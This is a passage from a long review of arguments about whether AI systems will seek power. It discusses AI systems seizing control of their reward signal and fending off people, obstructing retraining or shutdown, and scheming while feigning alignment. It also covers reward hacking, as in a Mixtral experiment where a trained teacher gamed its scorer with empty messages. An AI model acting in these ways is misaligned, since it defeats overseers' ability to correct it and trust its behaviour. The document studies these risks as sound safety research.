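If n different rearrangements each turn settings that lead to A into settings that lead to B, without ever producing the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as lead to A. In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a Pac-Man who goes for the highest value survives in the other four, a ratio of two to one. With three ways to survive, the ratio is three to one, which gives the 75% mentioned earlier.

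The condition is very weak. A Pac-Man who picks an outcome at random satisfies it, because no setting makes him favour death over the two fruits together. So does one who dies if the dial is on 1 and lives if it is on 2 to 6. The only simple procedure in the paper that fails is the one that picks death at every setting. This breadth makes the theorem more general but less useful as a warning, because even an agent that chooses at random counts as one that "tends to seek power".

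The worrying cases are those where the system is also competent. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player searches a temple full of traps for treasure. DQN, a deep RL algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not send it anywhere else. Suppose a learner can reach the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If it stays put to collect a key, that must be because it gets more reward for keys than for swords, and swapping the two rewards would send it to get the sword. Better learners should therefore be easier to retarget, and people want systems they can direct at many different tasks. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli thought that RL agents were harmless in this respect only because they could not yet learn the long sequences of actions needed to gain power.

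A planner with a world-model and a cost function is the clearest example of a design that meets Turner and Tadepalli's condition. Changing the cost function to favor different outcomes makes the planner pursue those instead. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any system whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes meets the condition.

For an RL agent, the setting is the reward function used in training, and the link from reward to behaviour is looser. Reward changes the network, but the trained network may not pursue reward in situations unlike its training. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore limits the prediction to learned policies "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. Turner and Tadepalli go further by assuming, in what they call speculation, that a highly capable agent will have internal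 goals and that different rewards would have given it different goals.

It is harder to say whether the theorem applies to a prompted LLM, and Turner and Tadepalli analyze only planning and RL. If the prompt is the setting, an LLM agent looks extremely retargetable, since changing "archive the files" to "delete the files" will usually change what it does. But users choose their prompts on purpose, so the share of all possible prompts that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown is weak evidence of what it will do in practice. A system can also be retargetable on some choices and not on others. Developers could in principle train a model that follows instructions about everything else but lets people switch it off whatever the prompt says. On that choice it would be no more retargetable than the Pac-Man who always dies, and the theorem would not apply to it. Whether training can reliably produce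 such a model is a question for experiments. A chatbot without scaffolding is retargetable mostly over its next words, and Turner and Tadepalli consider systems that people can redirect only at the level of single actions less concerning, though also less useful.

### An agent that has to guess what it is rewarded for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion without counting goals. They consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from evidence while planning in a world it does not fully know.

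Suppose a supervisor inspects an office every evening and types a score into a cleaning robot's console. The robot has to work out whether the clean floor or the typing earns the reward. The two have always gone together, so nothing it has seen rules out the typing. It can test this by typing in a score itself. If the reward arrives, its best plan from then on is to control the console and keep everybody away from it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' view that a sufficiently advanced RL agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

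The argument holds only if the agent meets all of the following conditions, and most of the designs in this debate fail to meet at least one.

- It learns its goal from a reward signal. A pure imitation learner has no reward to seize. An agent using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave, has a different kind of evidence. LeCun's planners needn't guess at their cost function, although a planner whose cost depends on a sensor could still do well by covering the sensor.
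- It thinks of the unintended explanation. This takes roughly human skill at forming hypotheses, and no strong built-in leaning towards the explanation its designers had in mind.
- It plans far ahead and finds the experiment worth trying. A myopic agent, which cares only about the near future, gains little from taking over the console. A risk-averse one might leave it alone in case the floor was the point after all.
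- It picks the best plan it can find. A quantiliser does not. It chooses at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and so seldom does anything outlandish.
- It can interfere, and can beat the people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that a system with only a few restricted actions may have no way to do so, but that access to the internet would open up many more.

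Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as ways to avoid the problem, but have concerns about each.

The argument from Cohen and colleagues is an awkward fit for an LLM trained with RL. The LLM's reward exists during training, but after release its weights normally stay fixed and there is no reward signal left to take control of. The argument applies only if training left the LLM with a lasting interest in reward, or if its developers keep training it on what it does in the world. An agent that keeps learning from reward for as long as it runs, as Sutton's design and brain-like AGI would, is much closer to the machine the argument describes.

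### Must a capable system maximise anything?

Much of this work assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, as Omohundro thought any self-improving system eventually would. Few people are trying to build an LLM that does this. Those who expect it anyway usually rely on a coherence argument like the one about Omohundro's traveller driving in circles. According to this argument, any agent whose preferences fit no utility function is open to similar losses. Yudkowsky and others expect training to remove these weaknesses until the agent is a utility maximiser. If this were right, further training would turn Grace's household robot made of reflexes into one too.

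Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs, but he is sceptical of this justification and refers readers to the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. Thornley denies that the theorems people cite establish it. The famous ones prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts like a utility maximiser, but not that breaking an axiom leads to a sure loss.

An agent with gaps in its preferences has no utility function, but it can still avoid being exploited through those gaps. Imagine someone who prefers a trip to Rome with a free dinner to the same trip without one, and who has no preference between Lisbon and either version of Rome. (This differs from finding them equally good, because then adding a dinner would tip the balance.) They might swap Rome with dinner for Lisbon, then Lisbon for plain Rome, and so lose the dinner for nothing. They can prevent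 this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

Even if the coherence argument works, you can predict almost nothing about what a system will do from the fact that it can be described as maximising a utility function. A robot that always turns left, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to a life of turning left and 0 to everything else. Predictions of power-seeking assume that utility depends on the state of the world, and the coherence theorems do not establish that.

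So competence alone doesn't show that a design is dangerous. The assumption that the system maximises something needs separate support. It is reasonable, for example, when the builders wrote a planner to maximise something or when training rewards results over long periods.

### Random goals and actual ones

Even for a perfectly rational agent, fewer things may be worth having regardless of its goals than Bostrom listed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices an agent with randomly selected desires would tend to favour. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance and to keep its present desires, as Bostrom expected. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found some tendency to preserve options, but does not think this amounts to wanting power over people. Disempowering humanity could close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer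 others to interact with. An agent that tends to keep its options open also need not go to great lengths to make them as secure as possible.

The tendency to keep one's desires is itself disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so hasn't failed to do what it required. This seems right about what counts as irrational, but it may not reassure an operator. A machine that foresees tomorrow's retraining still has its old goal today, and if it chooses actions by their predicted effect on that goal, it has a reason to obstruct the retraining. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* disputes an earlier step. Bostrom's argument needs some account of what it means for an action to "promote"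 a goal, and Sharadin argues that neither of the two main kinds of account, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the dangerous version of the conclusion.

Thorstad objects to the inference from theorems about most reward functions to the claim that AI systems will seek power to the point of catastrophe. He argues that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, whereas the case for AI risk needs a reason to think that systems would try to disempower humanity. An agent in the best possible position to achieve its goals has power in Turner and colleagues' sense, even if its goal is to save the whales.

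Another of his objections concerns how states are counted. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent moves about freely but can never leave and does nothing except count sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three end states outside it, the calculation that gave 75% for staying on now gives 97% for entering Dreamland. Either designers can solve the shutdown problem by telling their agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the 97 states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do. The second answer is surely right. The 75% therefore depends on treating the rewards of different states as unrelated, which a system that has learned what those states have in common would not do.

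Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the road and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do creates many more shuffles in which he is a criminal, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. The shuffled values would matter if a slightly different training run could easily have produced them, but the theorems don't model training.

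Thorstad himself says that technical assumptions about architecture may decide whether some of these arguments succeed. His reply is strongest for a system that has learned from a great deal of human text and knows that robbery is wrong. For an agent that has learned only from a score in a simulated world, nearby training runs might well produce very different goals. Even an LLM could know what people value without valuing it, so his reply gives a reason to doubt the counting but doesn't prove that an LLM's goals will be good.

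### What is left if the goal is unknown

Tarsney tries to defend the part of the idea that he thinks is true. He replaces the Markov decision process with decision trees, where an agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events that ends in some outcome. He assumes that the agent maximises utility, but almost nothing about what it values. He assumes only that every way of shuffling utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no pattern of utilities is impossible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

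Tarsney tries four definitions of "wider". Under the first, one position is wider than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and some more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the wider position. Under the second, the extra lotteries must also extend the range in every direction, as more money might for someone who can spend it on anything. The agent is then practically certain to choose the wider position and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. The other two definitions compare the size and shape of the ranges and ignore which outcomes they contain. These give weaker results, and under one of them, more power may not make the agent any more likely to choose a position.

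Survival roughly fits the definition on which more power only adds lotteries to an agent's options, because a living agent can usually do nothing and so get the same result as a dead one. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it. Gallow has objected that some definitions guarantee that power is useful, so it is uninteresting that power turns out to be useful. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary, but that we can still learn something from them about what an agent would give up or risk.

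He then proves that his own approach is limited, because no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes from one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes one outcome and likes the other three gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please, which depends on how it was built.

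The limit matters less when absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome would be at least as well off as in any other position, whatever it wanted, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Most utility maximisers would have reason to seek it unless they were already doing very well or stood to lose a lot by trying. The theorems predict much less in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life. The danger therefore depends a good deal on how far one system is ahead of everybody else, which no feature of its design determines by itself.

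Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might dislike seeking power, but suggests that if we know nothing about its preferences, we should think it equally likely to enjoy it. Developers, however, know a good deal about what they trained a system on. He also acknowledges that one agent's power does not always come at another's expense. For example, if four friends who are all too polite to disagree order a pizza together, each has absolute power over the toppings. He says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, which is a fair answer to anyone who wants certainty before acting. But he hasn't shown that the chance is 50%, because he hasn't argued that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

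### The arguments and their assumptions

Carlsmith's informal argument is in the table for comparison.

| Argument | What it assumes about the system | A system it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | It plans strategically and some of its objectives are unintended | One that never plans |
| Turner and colleagues | It chooses optimally in a finite world that it fully observes, and every shuffle of its rewards counts equally | One that learns imperfectly, or whose designers chose the reward with care |
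| Turner and Tadepalli | Changing a setting redirects the outcomes it brings about | One that accepts shutdown at every setting |
| Cohen and colleagues | It learns its goal from reward, plans far ahead, experiments, and can beat the people guarding the reward | A pure imitation learner, a myopic agent or a quantiliser |
| Coherence arguments | It loses every habit that leads to a sure loss, and only utility maximisers have no such habits | One with gaps in its preferences that never accepts anything worse than it has turned down |
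| Gallow, on the few tendencies he finds | It is instrumentally rational and its desires are random | One whose training makes some desires far likelier than others |
| Tarsney | It maximises expected utility, and nobody knows its final goals | One that dislikes seeking power for its own sake |
| Thorstad's reply to the theorems | It learns values well enough that very different ones were never close | One that has learned only from a crude score |

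## The view that language models escape the classic argument

Several of the theorems about power-seeking treat an AI's goals as if they were chosen at random. An LLM is instead trained first to imitate human text, and some critics think the classic argument therefore largely doesn't apply to LLMs.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and a co-author make this case in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They read the classic argument as depending on more than the orthogonality thesis, which claims only that an intelligent system can lack good goals. The argument also requires that an AI's final goal be effectively a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. But a system that gets its intelligence mainly by imitating people will probably pick up roughly human goals in the same way. Salib and his co-author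 think we see this when LLMs hold a conversation.

Proponents of this view add that, on the classic argument, better reasoners should have a stronger tendency to maximise something. The LLMs of 2025 reasoned very well, yet it was hard to imagine one using up the world to recount a pile of paperclips. This is weak evidence, because hardly anyone expected a chatbot to do that. Their point about where the goals come from is much stronger.

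Proponents of this view cite Gallow's doubts about instrumental convergence and also question whether an AI would want to improve itself. Salib argued in 2024 that a rational AI might not build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. Omohundro had assumed that a machine could study itself until it knew exactly what its goals were. That would be difficult for a neural network that understands its own weights no better than its engineers do.

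### Goals written in English

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that building chatbots, which don't plan much by themselves, into agents lowers the risk rather than bringing back the old dangers. They define a language agent as a program that repeatedly calls an LLM and keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with such agents. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election, and by the end of the day the whole town was discussing his chances.

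Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design makes three familiar problems much easier to solve. The first is specification gaming. Researchers tried to teach an RL agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the red brick over instead. You could simply ask a language agent to stack the bricks.

The second problem is goal misgeneralisation. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered, but you can tell a language agent which one you mean. The third problem is understanding why a system acts as it does. With a language agent, anyone can open the file containing its plan and read it.

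They illustrate what this might be worth with Carlsmith's numbers. If we take for granted that AGI arrives, his remaining four premises give

$$0.4\times0.65\times0.4\times0.95\approx0.10$$

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third of these by ten and halve the second, which lowers the result to about 0.05%. In a more cautious version, they halve the first and third and reduce the second by a quarter, which gives about 1.9%. They offer these figures as examples, not measurements, and count only catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI. Kirk-Giannini repeated this limit in a reply to Yum, who had argued that aligned systems would also be more useful to people who want to do harm.

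An instruction in English specifies the agent's task, but the LLM still determines the response. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a future GPT-10 with goals of its own that secretly serves those goals in how it plans a Valentine's Day party. They don't find this very worrying, because nobody tells the LLM that its outputs control an agent, and its weights stay fixed while the agent runs. It could therefore pursue a long scheme only by writing notes to itself in a memory that people can read.

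This was a fair reply when developers were wrapping software around a finished text predictor. It is much weaker when they train the LLM itself to work as an agent, because the model then has every opportunity to learn what effects its outputs have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected language agents to struggle with tasks that need practice or experiment, and thought investors might then favour RL. They suggested keeping RL in separate modules for narrow skills, but in models like DeepSeek's R1, developers have applied it to the LLM's own reasoning.

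### Counting goals and counting networks

The idea of goals as a random draw also supports the fear of scheming, which means pretending to share people's aims while planning to gain power and pursue different ones. In a report on scheming, Carlsmith noted that a model which behaves well in training for harmless reasons needs a fairly specific goal, while a schemer can have almost any goal, because pretending helps with nearly all of them. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

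Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything. For example, a network might learn to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost all of the functions that fit those examples are useless on new problems, because a function can get all 992 right and give any answers to the rest. Yet networks trained this way do work on new problems, and larger networks, which can represent more of the useless functions, usually do better.

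The useless networks are within reach of training. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately found some by rewarding a network for failing on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere, and their weights were often close to those of good networks. Ordinary training still produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data, so gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training data.

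Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate slot for a goal and a general-purpose engine that pursues whatever goal is in it. Suppose a hospital's planning system asks an LLM for thousands of ways to carry out an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The chosen plan might have the staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate. It probably wouldn't involve blackmailing the hospital's managers, because training on old lawsuits wouldn't lead the classifier to rate blackmail highly. So a system can search hard for a high score without becoming a creative schemer. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

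Commenters on the essay thought the counting argument could be repaired by no longer treating all goals as equally likely. If training favours simple functions, which would also explain why networks generalise, the argument can give simpler goals more weight. Being helpful in exactly the way people mean may not be among the simplest goals.

A network that has memorised its examples also differs from a schemer in that it gives wrong answers to new problems, so engineers notice and discard it. A schemer gives right answers for as long as doing so serves its goals, so good results on new problems don't count against scheming in the same way. But this reply only works if the system can work out that pretending is to its advantage, and one of the readers who made the reply was unsure how well that describes present LLMs. Belrose and Pope are right that counting alone shows very little, but their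 0.1% still looks too confident, because most of their evidence is about failures that engineers can see.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, states that such arguments work only if we have no strong reason to expect training to select the rarer kind of system. With LLMs, imitation is the obvious candidate for such a reason.

### Why a good imitator would not take over

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter are two of the three researchers who argued that an advanced RL agent would seize control of its own reward. They think imitation is a different matter. The argument of Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, runs as follows:

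1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If somebody did, they would very probably not accept human extinction.
3. A system that took total control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.
5. So it will probably not do this.

Greater capability helps here because a better imitator behaves more like a human. Improving a reward-seeker instead brings it closer to the maximum reward, which may require behaviour very different from anything a person would do.

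Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the network taking over the rest. Yudkowsky has pointed out that anything able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct his argument, that planner would then find that controlling people serves its goals. They reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. A network can work out how a person would order parts for a computer factory by email without sending any email. Human planning is also a bit lazy, and an accurate imitation of it would be too.

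David Krueger objects that "do X in the best possible way" is often a simpler description of what people did than "do X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the first instead of the second. But nobody in the training data ever took over the world to make sure they finished a task, and a system clever enough to do so should notice that. Gwern Branwen suggested that an LLM might decide it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that the human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world, so the text would describe a takeover without containing a working plan.

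The hardest objection for Cohen and Hutter is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019. In this scenario, the network contains a planner with its own goal, which imitates people faithfully during training so that gradient descent does not change it. Cohen and Hutter point out that during training such a planner contributes only its approval of what the imitating part produces. A component that always approved would do just as well, so gradient descent should gradually repurpose the planner's weights for something more useful.

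They trust this reply less than the rest of their case because it depends on the network's structure. If the network is recurrent or uses the same weights in several places, the planner and the imitator may overlap, which complicates the argument. Few other points in the debate depend on architecture in the engineer's narrow sense.

The main argument has a gap in its first step, which is about individual people. A company could run a million copies of a good imitator at many times human speed, and no human has ever been in that position. Even if we knew that each copy behaves like a decent person, we wouldn't know what all of them would do together.

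A bigger limit is that Cohen and Hutter defend only systems that imitate. They contrast these systems with RL agents and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict the planners. A modern LLM learns from both imitation and RL, so it is partly each kind of system.

### What reward does to an imitator

Salib and his co-author raise this difficulty with their own argument. They note that developers use RL on verifiable rewards to produce reasoning models, much as AlphaZero was trained, and AlphaZero mastered board games with strategies people found alien. If imitation pulled the first LLMs towards human behaviour, they warn in AI Frontiers, reasoning models "may swerve back in the other direction". The warning also weakens their earlier claim that the gains in reasoning had come mostly from imitation.

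How far a model swerves depends on how tightly developers hold it to its starting point. A common method subtracts a penalty from the reward. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write it, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the new one and r(x) is the reward for an output x. The KL divergence D measures how far the new model has moved, as the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The number β sets the price of moving. If β is zero, the best the model can do is put all its probability on whatever earns the most reward. Otherwise the best possible model is

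$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), so a smaller β means a looser hold. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for RL from human feedback and for RL on verifiable rewards.

Suppose the original model's odds of cheating on a task are one in a million, and cheating earns exactly 10 points more than each alternative. The formula multiplies those odds by exp(10/β).

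| β | Odds multiplied by | New chance of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 150 | about 0.015% |
| 1 | about 22,000 | about 2% |
| 0.5 | about 485 million | over 99% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 turns a rare lapse into the model's normal behaviour, even though the reward and the text it first learned from stay the same.

Both sides of the debate can use this formula. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, where the original model supplies the prior beliefs and the reward is the new evidence. Belrose and Pope cite the result to support their view that even RL mostly teaches a system to mimic some set of examples. That description is reasonable when training keeps the system close to the original model, but in the bottom row of the table the original model has almost no effect on the outcome.

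The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. Real training can reinforce only what the model actually tries, and something it does once in a million attempts may never come up. Anything with an original probability of zero stays at zero. Developers can also keep a model close to the original by stopping training early instead of using a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance. Training also favors cheating only when cheating earns more reward, and experiments on reward hacking can measure how often it does.

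### Close to the model, far from the person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that RL may be unsafe even if developers keep β large, because the original model only predicts what people would do. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A system that takes the action one time in a thousand is at zero distance from the model, although its distance from the person, by the same formula, is infinite.

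Predictions are most likely to go wrong in new situations. A careful imitator can't rule out much about what a person would do in a situation it has never seen, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour. For example, the person could be described as someone who "acts like this" or as someone who "acts like this until some event E happens, then maximises reward". If E has never happened, both descriptions fit everything the imitator has seen. The second is slightly longer, so the imitator gives it less weight, but not much less, and RL can then build on it.

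Cohen and colleagues proved this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. They showed that after any unprecedented event, some policy earns almost the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. How close it stays depends mainly on how briefly the reward and the event can be described. More training data helps by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, but it helps extremely slowly.

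They also tried a small experiment with Mixtral, an open LLM. The base model played a student in a written conversation, and the researchers used RL to train a copy of it to play the teacher. The teacher received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) per conversation, instead of setting β. For scale, making a one-in-a-million behaviour certain takes about 14 nats.

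With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the scoring program counted as neutral and gave half marks every time. The teacher used most of its 20 nats on the first few silences. Later ones used almost none, because by then the base model gave further silence a high probability. With 10 nats, the teacher also shifted toward silence, but less successfully. Ten nats is enough to make certain something that happens in one of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent when a student writes "I didn't want to bother you". GPT-3.5, another LLM, rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in about 89% of comparisons.

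The experiment shows a model abandoning human-like behaviour while staying within a fairly tight limit. The result, a silent teacher, isn't a catastrophe, and the experiment didn't test the theory's claim that behaviour which nearly maximises reward tends to be simple. The proof also relies on an idealised imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with an imitator that avoids whatever a person might not do and asks for help when it is unsure. In 2024 they knew of no practical way to build one.

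### Whether the character would survive

By 2026 much of the disagreement was about personas. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* that an LLM learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents the same idea in *The persona selection model* and holds that the later training doesn't fundamentally change the character's nature.

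This would explain some odd results. Researchers who fine-tuned a model on archaic names for birds found that it began to answer other questions in Victorian prose, as if they had selected a character from the nineteenth century. It would also support the optimists' view. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* describes alignment as a disposition that a model inherits from its training text and keeps when developers turn it into an agent.

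Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar conclusion in January 2026. *On the adolescence of technology* quotes him rejecting the assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and saying that they inherit a wide range of human-like motivations. Yudkowsky objected that this description does not fit even a paperclip maximiser. Amodei's evidence concerns present models, while Yudkowsky's argument is about a superintelligence.

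*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay from early 2026, accepts the persona model for the sake of argument and still expects disaster. It agrees that the Claude character seems well-behaved now. If a robot running Claude wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way, the character makes it unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, or to choose that plan if it did. But the training text contains no real superintelligence for the model to imitate. If RL makes the model superintelligent, it will have to extrapolate what a kind superintelligence would do in situations no human has thought about.

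People extrapolate their values too, but the author thinks they do it through a different process. The essay caricatures RL as solving programming problems over and over for doses of heroin and electric shocks, and nobody would choose to grow wiser that way. There is no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same values, and the author thinks human values are so complicated that getting them slightly wrong would be fatal.

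Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people have no example of a kind superintelligence to follow either, so the problem would also affect attempts to make humans more intelligent. Another expected the model's motivations to persist through training, so it would never suddenly realise it was superintelligent and have to guess how to behave. On this view, the danger is a character that only pretended to be good, or that learned resentment from stories of rebellious slaves and machines, and that reveals its true motives once it has enough power. A third argued that rewards for short tasks don't seem to change a model's long-run aims, and that you could train an extremely strong programmer to pursue almost any vision of the future.

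The RL formula gives that last reader some support. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly the same, however weakly training holds the model to its starting point. Rewarding good code should therefore leave a model's kindness unchanged, unless kindness lowers its reward. But the formula treats every output separately, and networks don't learn that way. The persona model predicts that bad habits will spread, because training a character to be bad in one respect selects for characters who are bad in others. Evidence for personas is therefore also evidence that a careless reward could damage one. Nobody yet knows how much RL a model could undergo and still keep a good character, and the behaviour of present models can't settle the question.

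A more modest hope is that the character doesn't have to survive all the way to superintelligence. One reader suggested using human-level AI systems as safety researchers, since the training text has plenty of people at that level to imitate, and leaving the problem of superintelligence to them. Their help would have to come before somebody builds a superintelligence anyway. The essay's author expects that if a future Claude refused to work on its successors, it would be retrained.

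Even an AI system with a perfectly human character might not be safe. Salib and his co-author point out that humans are dangerous to one another, partly because they compete for scarce resources, and that people and AI systems would compete as well. Whether the AI systems cooperated or used force would depend partly on how they expected people to treat them. Salib and his co-author want the law to let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that they have something to lose from a conflict. But property is also a form of power, and Kulveit and colleagues' warning about people losing their economic leverage would apply at least as much to AI systems that own property as to those that don't.

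## The view that the danger lies in brain-like reinforcement learners

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training and now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, agrees with much of what the optimists believe about LLMs. He thinks they behave fairly well because they imitate people. He finds it implausible that Claude's niceness is only a front for a secret plot, or at least he did before developers began using a lot of RL on verifiable rewards. But he expects superintelligence to come from a design that works more like the brain and doesn't learn by imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that without new ideas about safety, such a system would pursue its goals without caring at all whether people live or die. He thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent or less is far too optimistic.

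### A part that learns and a part that steers

In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the part that learns from scratch is mainly the cortex, which builds the world-model by predicting what the senses will pick up next. The hypothalamus and brainstem are the fixed part and supply the reward that steers the rest, with specific circuits that evolution built for things like pain and hunger.

*New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* describes the 2026 revision of Byrnes's introductory series, in which he argues that everything people want, even friendship and justice, ultimately comes from the steering part. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and others that control parenting, and he expects the same to be true of people. A system that only learns to predict its sensory input will learn what the world is like, but that won't give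 it any desires. If programmers set MuZero's reward to zero in every situation, it would act at random forever and never start to pursue justice.

Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, agrees with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes acknowledges that most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, would probably disagree, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. Even if they are right, Byrnes's worry about safety could still hold, because programmers who copied only the brain's general learning methods would leave out those inherited abilities and any kindness that came with them. But a machine built this way might also work much less well than he expects.

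Engineers would call this actor-critic model-based RL. Besides the world-model, it has a critic, which estimates how much reward a plan would bring, and an actor, which picks what to do on the basis of those estimates. A standard method called temporal-difference learning corrects the critic after each step:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big]$$

V(s) is the critic's estimate for the current situation s, r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount rate and α sets the size of the correction. If the critic's estimate is 2, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next situation is 5, and α is 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.3. No term in the rule depends on what a person would have done.

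Byrnes therefore thinks brain-like AGI has more in common with MuZero than with an LLM on safety. The main difference from MuZero is that it would make long plans in the real world instead of on a game board, and would keep learning for as long as it ran.

### Why watching people would not make it kind

In pre-training, an LLM learns that the next letter in some passage is "a", and it then writes "a" itself in that context. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior", because nothing in the brain works that way. There is no simple way to translate the sound of a word into the larynx movements needed to say it. People imitate each other only when they want to. You are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does.

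Byrnes asks readers to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue. They learn that people can stand there and that Ahmed gets an ice cream after a few minutes, which gives them a reason to join him only if they already like ice cream. Most people would also feel a slight pull to fit in with Ahmed or to judge him, which he attributes to innate social drives. A machine without those drives could fully understand Ahmed's feelings and still treat them as more facts about its surroundings, as a hunter might treat a deer's feelings.

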